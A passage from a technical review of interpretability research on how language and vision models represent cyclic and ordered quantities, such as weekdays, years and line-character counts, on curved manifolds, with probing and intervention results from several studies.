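In a plane of two higher components, an open curve can look like a loop. The circle of years in GPT-2 appeared in the third and fourth components, so it doesn't show that 1999 leads back to 1900. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, can predict the year accurately even when the years lie along a strongly curved path, because a sum of sines can approximate a straight line. On an evenly spaced cycle, the best probe leaves 39% of the variance in position unexplained with one harmonic, 17% with three and 6% with ten.

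### Curves and lines in a vision network

Vision networks allow a more direct comparison with steerable filters because one can transform the input. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, studied the fifth layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The network's design does not force it to treat rotated pictures alike.

Gorton showed the network each picture at 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and did the same with its mirror image. Gorton then trained a group crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, to take the activation vector for the original picture and predict the vectors at the corresponding point in all 32 versions. Each feature in the crosscoder's dictionary therefore consists of 32 blocks, one for each version. Comparing the blocks shows how the representation of a curve or a line changes as the picture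 turns.

For curves, the blocks matched again only after a rotation of 360 degrees, while for lines they matched after 180. A curve has an inside and an outside, so, like an edge, it looks the same again only after a full turn. The derivatives of a Gaussian show the same difference, with the first repeating after 360 degrees and the second after 180.

Steering requires a small basis for all the rotated copies as well as a return to the start, and Gorton did not test for such a basis. Gorton recounts that earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect curves of one orientation. As a curve turns, one neuron's activity falls and another's rises. If these neurons were so narrowly tuned that copies 22.5 degrees apart had nothing in common, the 16 rotated blocks would span 16 dimensions and no smaller basis would exist.

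The similarities between the blocks could show how many dimensions the representation has. If the blocks have equal lengths and their similarity depends only on the angle θ between them, the Fourier coefficients of the similarity curve give the power in each harmonic, as in Perona's method for filters. A curve that followed cos θ would mean two dimensions, while a narrow peak would mean many. One could also try to predict eight of the 16 blocks from the other eight. This should work if the representation contains no harmonic above the third, because eight evenly spaced samples are enough to determine the harmonics up to that point.

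### Distance along the curve

A subspace can contain the right values in the right order and still distort the distances between them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat order and distance as separate questions. They describe a feature's contribution to an activation as the product of a non-negative number, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a unit vector that depends on the feature's value. Their first hypothesis is that values and unit vectors correspond one to one and continuously. The vectors then form a representation manifold, a curve or surface connected in the same way as the values. For example, the values of a cyclic feature form a loop, and the dates on a timeline form an open curve. If the values are discrete, the vectors form only a discrete set of points.

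Their second hypothesis is that for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between the values. They prove that lengths along the manifold are then proportional to lengths along the scale of values. For a set of harmonics with amplitudes Aₙ, the constant of proportionality is

√(Σ n²Aₙ² / Σ Aₙ²),

which is the speed along the path from the section on noise, divided by the length of the vector.

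To test this, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. For the dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, these distances were almost proportional to the number of days, with a correlation of 0.97. The twentieth-century years in GPT-2 were in nearly perfect order, but recent years were further apart. The distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, on a logarithmic scale of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as 1900 to 1910. Years in GPT-2 therefore don't seem to have the simple symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, although they may have it on the logarithmic scale.

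The two theories also conflict over whether the path can be infinitely long. With an exponential decay, n²aₙ² hardly changes with n, so each further harmonic lengthens the path and its total length has no limit. The second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues requires a finite length. In practice the number of components is finite, but the measured length depends on how many one keeps. For the dates and colours, Modell and colleagues found simple distances only after projecting the embeddings onto a few components. They doubt that the other components are mostly noise, since these often show clear structure too.

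A network may represent a simple variable, such as the month, as a curve through many dimensions because the next layer starts with weighted sums, and the curve's shape limits what those sums can compute. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, every weighted sum of the coordinates is a shifted and scaled cosine. A sum that peaks at January is therefore 87% as large at February and 50% as large at March. A sharper peak requires higher harmonics, which add dimensions to the curve, just as a more narrowly tuned steerable filter requires more basis filters.

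### From a candidate to coordinates

Suppose a search has turned up a subspace for a cyclic quantity with m evenly spaced values θⱼ. The filter theory then suggests how to read an angle from it:

1. Average the activations for each value, and subtract the mean of these averages. Call the results xⱼ. Without this step, the path may not go around the origin, and the angle would be meaningless.
2. For each harmonic n below m/2, compute the vectors uₙ = (2/m) Σ xⱼ cos nθⱼ and vₙ = (2/m) Σ xⱼ sin nθⱼ. The fitted path is the sum of uₙ cos nθ + vₙ sin nθ over the harmonics.
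3. Keep the harmonics that reappear in new data. Each one adds two dimensions.
4. If uₙ and vₙ differ in length or aren't perpendicular, the path in their plane is an ellipse. Rescale the plane to make it a circle, then read the angle and divide it by n.

Skipping the final rescaling distorts the angle, as it did for the filters at 0 and 45 degrees. But rescaling turns any ellipse into a circle, so a round plot afterward is not evidence that the representation is circular.

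The third step needs new data because noise in thousands of dimensions also produces harmonics. With 4,096 dimensions, one unit of noise in each, and 100 sentences for each weekday, u₁ will have a length of about 3.4 even if nothing in the activations depends on the day. To check whether u₁ is only noise, one can compute it separately from two halves of the sentences and take the dot product of the two vectors. The dot product averages zero if there is only noise, and the squared length of the true vector otherwise.

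A good fit is also weak evidence when there are few values. For the seven days of the week, three harmonics have six vectors, which can fit any seven averages exactly, in any order. If the seven directions were unrelated, each harmonic would hold about a third of the power, so the first must hold clearly more than that to suggest a circle. One can compare the first harmonic's share in calendar order with its share in each of the 360 different ways of arranging the days around a circle. If calendar order gives the largest share, chance is an unlikely explanation.

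For quantities without a natural cycle, harmonics may be the wrong functions to fit. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which learns the functions from the data. It first looks for the smooth function of the value, with mean 0 and variance 1, that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts best. It then repeats the search, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with those already found. Finally, it fits the direction in which the activations change with each function. For evenly spread values on a symmetric cycle, the functions would be sines and cosines. To count dimensions, one adds functions until the predictions on new data are no better than guessing the mean.

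Modell applied the probe to the language model Llama 2-7b, using the titles of about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The easiest function to predict was almost exactly the release year, and the next easiest curved up and down over the period. Weighted sums of the first five functions roughly separated the decades. For about 17,400 places in the United States, similar weighted sums picked out many individual states.

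The method assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the activation. If films made up a larger share of recent titles than of old ones, for example, the fitted curve would partly represent the difference between films and books. Modell also estimates that the method may need tens of thousands of examples for large models, far more than the few dozen sentences that are enough to plot a circle of weekdays.

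As a first check that the curve affects the model's output, Modell added the curve's vector for a chosen year, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the end of each of 1,400 titles. The model then became more likely to give a release date within two years of the chosen year. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade the work came out, and had disappeared by layer 20.

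## Checking that the network computes with the coordinate

A probe can succeed on a property that the rest of the network never uses. Barez and colleagues add that an accurate probe may have picked up a correlated property, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech, and that a very flexible probe can fit noise.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates what a probe reads from what the model uses. It ranks the same dictionary features twice, once by the probe's weights and once by how strongly each feature affects the model's choice between "true" and "false". It then changes the top features of each ranking, and random features for comparison, to show which ones affect the probe's output and which affect the model's.

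For a subspace, the weights allow a more specific prediction. A layer starts with weighted sums, so if w is a row of its weights and the activation moves by d within the subspace, the corresponding sum changes by w·d, which is zero when w is perpendicular to the subspace. One can then look for rows that lie largely within the subspace, predict from w·d what a change in the coordinates should do, and intervene to check.

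An intervention can mislead if the researcher doesn't also examine the weights. Suppose that one component of an activation, u, varies with the month but no later layer uses it, while another, v, affects the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Two sentences have (u, v) = (0, 0) and (1, 0). If a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal u = v from the second sentence to the first, (0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because v is no longer 0, even though the model doesn't use u.

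### A count of characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) combined all these steps in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails, the model predicts where each line will end. It receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the earlier lines are, and how long the next word is.

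In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten more with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. When the context calls for "tin" instead, the word fits and the model writes it.

To find how the model represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve with two ends, and six principal components explain 95% of their variance. A linear probe still works well, as it does for the years, which also lie on a curve. It accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count.

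Ten features from a dictionary of 10 million track the character count. Each covers one stretch of the curve and overlaps with its neighbours, and for most counts two are active together. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so at a count of 50 the activation lies between their vectors. Rebuilding the activations from all ten features gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks at the feature vectors.

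Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, so the model distinguishes 20 from 25 more easily than 120 from 125. Probes trained to identify the exact count are typically off by 5 characters.

The curve twists because six dimensions are too few for 150 separate values. With 150 dimensions, each count's vector could resemble its near neighbours and be perpendicular to all the rest. Six dimensions keep only the strongest waves of this similarity pattern, which leaves ripples beside the main peak, as truncating a Fourier series does. The vectors in Claude show the same ripples, with similarity falling below zero as the counts move apart and then rising again.

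### Comparing the count with the line width

A transformer moves information between tokens with attention heads. At each token, a head multiplies the activation by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the activations of all tokens so far by another matrix to get keys. Each token's score is the dot product of the query with its key. The head converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average vectors it computes from those tokens.

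Claude represents the width of a line on a second curve, at the newline token that ends the line. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves. In the original activations, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its two matrices, the similarity reaches almost 1, and the best match for a count is a slightly larger width. The head therefore gives the newline a high weight when the line is nearly full. The matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produce almost none of this pattern.

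A simplified version with one circle shows why the same head works for every line width. Let each character take up 2 degrees, so a count of i is at 2i degrees and a width of k is at 2k degrees. If the query matrix turns the count by another 10 degrees, the score is

cos[2°(k − i − 5)],

which is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 characters wide or 100. Ten characters away from this peak, the score is still 0.94. Adding equally strong second and third harmonics, which makes six dimensions, reduces it to 0.74 of the maximum. A one-dimensional code can't make this comparison, because the product of a count and a width just keeps growing as either one increases.

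One boundary head isn't enough to tell how much space is left. The first head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and because it lies almost along a line, it can't form a curve that would separate them. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there must be other boundary heads, and they found two more in the same layer with different offsets. The three outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve that represents the number of remaining characters, and two principal components capture 92% of its variance.

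Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text, it ranked a place that needed a newline above one that didn't 91% of the time.

They also traced how the model builds the count. Five heads in the first layer produce a rough estimate, and heads in the second layer refine it. One of the five puts all its attention on the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line, which indicates that the line is still short. After about eight tokens it puts none there, and its output indicates a count of about 40, corrected for unusually short or long tokens.

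### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the count subspace from one early layer. This greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ(c) is the average activation for a count of c, the intervention replaces an activation a with

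a − μ(42) + μ(c).

The word needs ten characters and the limit is 50, so the model should stop predicting a newline when c is 40 or less. They made this change in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing only the six coordinates altered whether the model broke the line. Substituting averages in the two-dimensional subspace that represents the remaining characters also changed the prediction.

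Another test changed only the text, without putting any artificial activation into the model. Some of the counting heads also give weight to the symbol "@@", which marks a position in listings of changes to computer code. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that inserting it into ordinary prose would disturb the count. It did, and the model no longer favoured a newline, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. They tried 180 pairs of characters at the same place. Most lowered the probability somewhat but left the newline as the top prediction. Pairs that drew more weight from the heads tended to have larger effects, which supports the account of the heads.

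T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated part of the study in openly available models and also found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in the line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting.

### How far this is steering

The boundary heads share the central property of steerable filters. A fixed matrix moves the vector for any count to the position that matches a slightly higher count, just as the matrix exp(τB) shifts a filter's coordinates. However, the head uses the shifted vector only to compute a comparison score and doesn't write the higher count back into the activation.

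Not every rippled curve allows such a shift. In a simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their near neighbours and repelled all the others. The points formed a curve with similar ripples, but in general no linear map slides such a curve along itself.

They prove that such a map exists for an idealised closed curve. The proof starts with one vector per count, in as many dimensions as there are counts, and the similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart their counts are around the curve. Shifting every coordinate by one place then turns each vector into the next. The similarity matrix is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, and the shift maps the plane spanned by each sine and cosine pair to itself. The shift therefore still works when only the strongest waves are kept, as long as each sine is kept or dropped together with its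 matching cosine. The result is an invariant subspace like that of a steerable filter, with position in place of orientation.

The curve in Claude has two ends, so a shift by five characters has no point to move a count of 150 to. The match can therefore hold only over a limited range, like Teo and Hel-Or's local steerability. The spacing is also uneven, so rotating every point by the same angle shifts the count by more characters where the curve packs them closer together. If the spacing were logarithmic, for example, a rotation that moved 40 to 45 would move 120 to 135. The actual curve is fairly close to evenly spaced waves, though, which explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

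A program with steerable filters can also choose any angle each time it runs. Each boundary head, however, has one offset fixed during training, so the model needs several heads to cover different distances from the end of the line.

### Numbers on a helix

In a sum such as 37 + 25, the size of the shift depends on the second number, so no fixed offset will do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of this kind in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They fitted the activation for a number a with nine functions. These are a itself, and the cosine and sine of 360° × a/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the shape a generalised helix, because it moves along a line while going round several circles. (For whole numbers, the sine with period 2 is always zero, so eight functions do the work.)

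Adding 3 moves the point three units along the line and turns the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 by 180, 216, 108 and 10.8 degrees, respectively. If the second number can vary, the trigonometric formula for turning a filter has two variable angles, one for each number. Applying it then requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which no fixed linear map can do.

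To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number, such as 52 + 25, and replaced the activation at 52 with the helix's value for 37. They measured how much this increased the model's score for 62, the answer to 37 + 25, and averaged the increase over 100 pairs of sums. The table gives the largest average increase at any layer of GPT-J.

| Replacement for the activation | a + b | a divided by 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
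|---|---|---|---|
| Complete original activation | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix with nine functions | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix does better than the nine principal components, even though these capture more variance than any other nine dimensions. The helix therefore preserves the information the model uses to add. For division and multiplication, the principal components do better, so the activations must contain information that the model uses for those tasks and that the helix misses.

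A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the remaining 20%, but one fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum of the two numbers, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough for the model to answer 80% of the test addition problems correctly. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with values predicted from the helices preserves about three-quarters of this performance.

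Kantamneni and Tegmark call this process the "Clock" algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. Their evidence for rotation is that the model starts with helices for the two inputs and produces a helix for their sum. At the last token, the sum's helix fits less well in Llama than in the other two models, so they suspect that Llama partly uses another method.

They also tested whether GPT-J could add along a straight line instead. A line fitted to the activations for 0 to 99 has an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. Over the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and choosing the right whole number requires an error below 0.5. A probe can therefore have a nearly perfect R² and still read the value too imprecisely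 for the computation.

### A calendar circle that doesn't do the adding

Llama 3.1-8B also represents the months on a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, although it could have rotated halfway around the circle.

The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months simply by moving around a circle. If it did, going from December to January should be no harder than going from March to April. But with offsets of up to 24 months, the model is always right when the month's number plus the offset is 12 or less, and right only 55% of the time when the sum is larger.

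To find where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues trained a search for subspaces whose coordinates encode one part of the question. For example, copying the coordinates for the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, copying the coordinates in an eight-dimensional subspace gave the expected answer for 93% of new question pairs. Just after the MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying could now transfer the answer's month. The model therefore combines the starting month and the offset in this MLP. A probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at this token until layers 22 to 25.

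Feucht and colleagues then copied coordinates between different tasks. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. These interventions gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers although both correspond to March, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a months prompt made the model answer "February".

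The weights support the same conclusion. In this MLP, 28 neurons (about 0.2%) write mainly into the subspace that holds the sum. Silencing them has a large effect, while silencing all the other neurons in the MLP has a small one.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active in this MLP | The 28 neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Months, offsets of 1 to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
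| Weekdays, offsets of 1 to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes into the plane with its own period. No group has a period of 7, 12 or 24. When the question asks for the time four hours after 18:00, the contributions in the plane with period 5 add up to a vector at roughly 144 degrees, the angle for 22. Llama therefore answers calendar questions using the angles of base-10 numbers.

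Feucht and colleagues also set these angles to those of another sum. On average, the answer shifted as predicted, but they had to make the vectors ten times their normal length, and on some prompts the answer hardly changed. Vectors that long don't occur on ordinary inputs, so this is weaker evidence than copying coordinates between prompts.

The calendar circle may still have a role, because the model has to identify the month as August before it can add 8. Moving a point around the circle could change the answer by changing the starting month, whichever method the model uses to add. The study covers only one model and only questions about adding time, and it doesn't explain how 14 becomes February. It is also unclear how the model numbers the weekdays, since the transferred sums were four higher than they would be if Monday counted as 1.

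### Moving along a curve

An intervention can move an activation to a new value in a straight line or along the curve on which the values lie. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, compared the two paths in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations followed a curve.

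Sarfati and colleagues tried to change a predicted mean of 300 to 500. Moving the activation in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 shifted the mean, but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Moving it along the curve shifted the mean and kept the width close to 100. Probes could separate neighbouring means with high accuracy at every layer, but a probe trained on 300 and 350 worked only for nearby values. A straight direction can therefore match the curve well locally but move away from it over a longer distance.

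The distributions might be wide because a straight path passes through activations that represent uncertainty about the mean, so they don't necessarily show that the model has broken down. The model's own predictions also widened for a while when the numbers in a list switched suddenly from a mean of 300 to 700.

### Neat curves and untidy ones

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for curves like Claude's in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They examined bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table row and column, and the number of digits in a number. For brackets and table columns, one principal component explained more than 90% of the variance among the averages. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 leading dictionary features for brackets responded mainly to particular depths.

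Probes predicted the size of numbers fairly well, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new text, but the averages needed four or five components and the features followed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar emphasise that none of the top 20 features rose or fell steadily with size, but features that tile a curve needn't do so either, because each peaks over its own stretch. The erratic shapes of the response curves are better evidence of disorder. The bracket result is also less clear than it seems, because the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, so the single component may mostly separate depth 0 from the rest.

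They also measured how much each attention head's query matrix rearranges the distances between averages. In Qwen, some heads rearranged the averages strongly for both indentation and number size but kept the values in order only for indentation. A strong rearrangement alone therefore doesn't show that a head computes with the order.

When Bassi and Tomar swapped three coordinates between table cells in different columns, the accuracy of the probe in Gemma-2-2B fell from 92% to 18%. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the information the probe reads is concentrated in those three dimensions. Bassi and Tomar say it doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depends on them, because they measured the probe's answer and not the model's.

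### What each test supports

| Result | What one can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the value on new inputs | The activation contains the value, or something correlated with it | Whether any later layer reads it |
| Removing the subspace harms one task, and removing random ones doesn't | The task depends on something in the subspace | Whether it depends on the direction |
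| Replacing the coordinates gives the output for the new value | The coordinates can control the output | Whether the model uses the same route on ordinary inputs |
| Weights acting on the subspace have the predicted effect, and changing them harms the task | The computation uses the coordinates in the predicted way | How exact the rule is, and whether it covers other tasks |
| Coordinates from one task work in another | The two tasks share a representation | How each task reads the result |

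None of these results shows that the values between the tested ones mean anything, since replacing the average for 42 with the average for 38 would work equally well if the model treated the counts as 150 ordered labels.

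## Telling a continuous value from a set of discrete states

The weekday circle is a good test case for the space between known values, because three groups have intervened on it in different ways and disagree about what lies between the days.

### Changing the starting day

Engels and colleagues gave language models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 questions, and the same design with months gives 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give.

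To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation at the starting day to a point on a circle. They then moved this point to another day's angle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, so only the two circle coordinates still identified a day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question with the other starting day. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

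The circle found with a sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as the fitted circle at layer 8 of Mistral. Intervening on it lowered the original answer's score relative to the new one to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle. When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

The two coordinates can therefore set the starting day, although Feucht and colleagues later found that a related Llama model uses base-10 numbers for the addition step. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to 100 angles at various distances from the centre and recorded which day the model ranked highest. That day depended mostly on the angle. But a plot of the highest-ranked day will have sharp borders between days whether the angle encodes a continuous value or seven labels.

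Engels and colleagues had earlier found that the activations for days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. They therefore tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and also "morning" and "evening". At layer 30 of Mistral's 32 layers, the early phrases lay slightly towards the previous day and the late ones slightly towards the next. They took this as evidence of a continuous notion of time, but didn't test whether the model uses these small shifts.

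### Moving along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied questions of the same kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They read the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and joined the seven averages with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words.

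Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, but most of the points compared came from the fitted stretches between the averages, in both spaces. The correlation therefore can't show that an activation between two days produces an output between them.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the activation with 50 successive points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the activation curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and words other than weekdays sometimes became more probable than any day. The outputs also stayed closer to the fitted output curve when the path followed the activation curve, with a total distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for the straight line.

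A straight line does badly partly because it can pass near the centre of the circle, far from the curve. On an evenly spaced circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 radii from the centre. For neighbouring days the midpoint is at 0.90 radii, and the line nearly coincides with the curve. The straight-line intervention also replaced the whole activation, while the curved one replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest, which may account for some of the difference in results.

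Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The path they found matched the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. They concluded that the geometry of the activations shapes the model's behaviour. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes both the activations and the outputs as seven clusters arranged in a circle, with a path fitted through them.

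### Seven steps also rotate a plane

One would expect a circle through seven clusters even if the seven days are the only possible values. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) lists the irreducible blocks for rotation by any angle and for cyclic groups, such as the one that counts through the week. Both lists contain the same planes, but the list for a cyclic group stops at about half the group's size. The week has a fixed line and three planes, in which moving forward one day turns the vector by 51.4, 102.9 and 154.3 degrees respectively. Together, these blocks have seven dimensions, as many as there are days.

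The list stops because higher harmonics repeat the lower ones. In the plane of the eighth harmonic, one day would be a turn of 411.4 degrees, which ends in the same place as a turn of 51.4 degrees. A path that makes a full extra turn between one day and the next therefore passes through the same seven points as the simple circle. By the sampling theorem, the points determine the path between them only if the higher harmonics are absent. The designer of a steerable filter knows which harmonics it contains, but higher harmonics in a network can't be ruled out from seven averages.

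Karkada and colleagues derived such circles from the statistics of text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends their result to any finite group, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. It proves that if a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, the learned embeddings consist of the group's irreducible blocks. The cyclic group is one such group, so seven names are enough to produce a circle.

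### Steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the space between the representations of the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They put each day into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided weekday arithmetic in the main tests because it pushes the model to choose a day. The model gives the seven day names 74% of the probability when it answers an arithmetic question, compared with 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

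They fitted a ring through the seven averages with the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues. To move a sentence's activation a to a position u on the ring, they replaced it with

a + σ(u) − c,

where σ(u) is the point on the ring and c is the average for the sentence's own day. This keeps whatever distinguishes the sentence from others about the same day. Gupta and colleagues changed the activation at the day's name, at layer 2, and measured the effect at the full stop, seven-eighths of the way through the model.

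In Llama, equal steps around the ring changed the output little near each day and much more between days, so a plot of the total change looked like a staircase. This contrast became stronger from layer to layer.

They then measured local sensitivity with the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of the later activation per unit change in each coordinate of the earlier one. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A small change to the earlier activation in a random direction produces a change in the later activation whose typical size is proportional to this norm.

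The reason for measuring sensitivity comes from an experiment in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which gradually mixed the activations from two prompts after the first layer. For dissimilar prompts, the output usually stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For two similar sentences, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Randomly initialised models had no flat stretches, and the jumps became sharper with training. If the activations a model normally produces lie in flat regions, low sensitivity could help identify those activations.

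Gupta and colleagues computed the norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre of the ring. In Llama, the norm had seven minima, one at each day of the week, which extended outwards like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
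| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The minima in overall sensitivity are shallow in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2 XL. The large differences are along the ring, the direction that matters for continuity.

The weekday names could produce the seven peaks by themselves, because their scores change a lot around the ring, even where the names are very improbable. Gupta and colleagues therefore set the probability of weekday tokens to zero and recalculated the change in the output. The effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and they were no more similar to weekday names than random tokens were.

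Even a clear staircase doesn't prove that the early representation is discrete. A network could hold a continuous value in layer 2 and then round it to the nearest day in a later layer. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing whether any input puts an activation between the days and whether its position there matters.

### The hour of the day

Time of day is the obvious candidate for what the angles between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle would represent. If the circle represented the week continuously, 360 degrees would correspond to 168 hours, and the midnight after Tuesday would be about 26 degrees past Tuesday noon. Olah suggested looking for such a midnight point.

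Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was 9 pm on Tuesday" with 22 clock times. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, equivalent to about three hours on a continuous circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. As we saw, phrases about the weather cause shifts of similar size.

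The activation encoded the clock time, but 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. The time dominated the first principal component, while the weekday circle occupied the second and third. Llama therefore seems to represent 9 pm on Tuesday roughly as the sum of a vector for Tuesday and a vector for the time.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model uses the small shifts within the plane by giving it 12 unfinished sentences, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the model's predicted hour by adding up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time, then averaging the hours on a 24-hour circle.

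They moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway along the ring towards the next or previous day, and the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then took the difference between activations for late and early phrases, removed its component along the ring, and applied a change of the same length in the remaining direction. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. A change in a random direction moved it by less than 0.03 hours.

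The off-ring result shows that a change of this size at this token can affect the predicted hour. Without it, the lack of an effect along the ring could mean that the intervention was too weak, or that the model doesn't read the time from the weekday token.

### Doubt about the day

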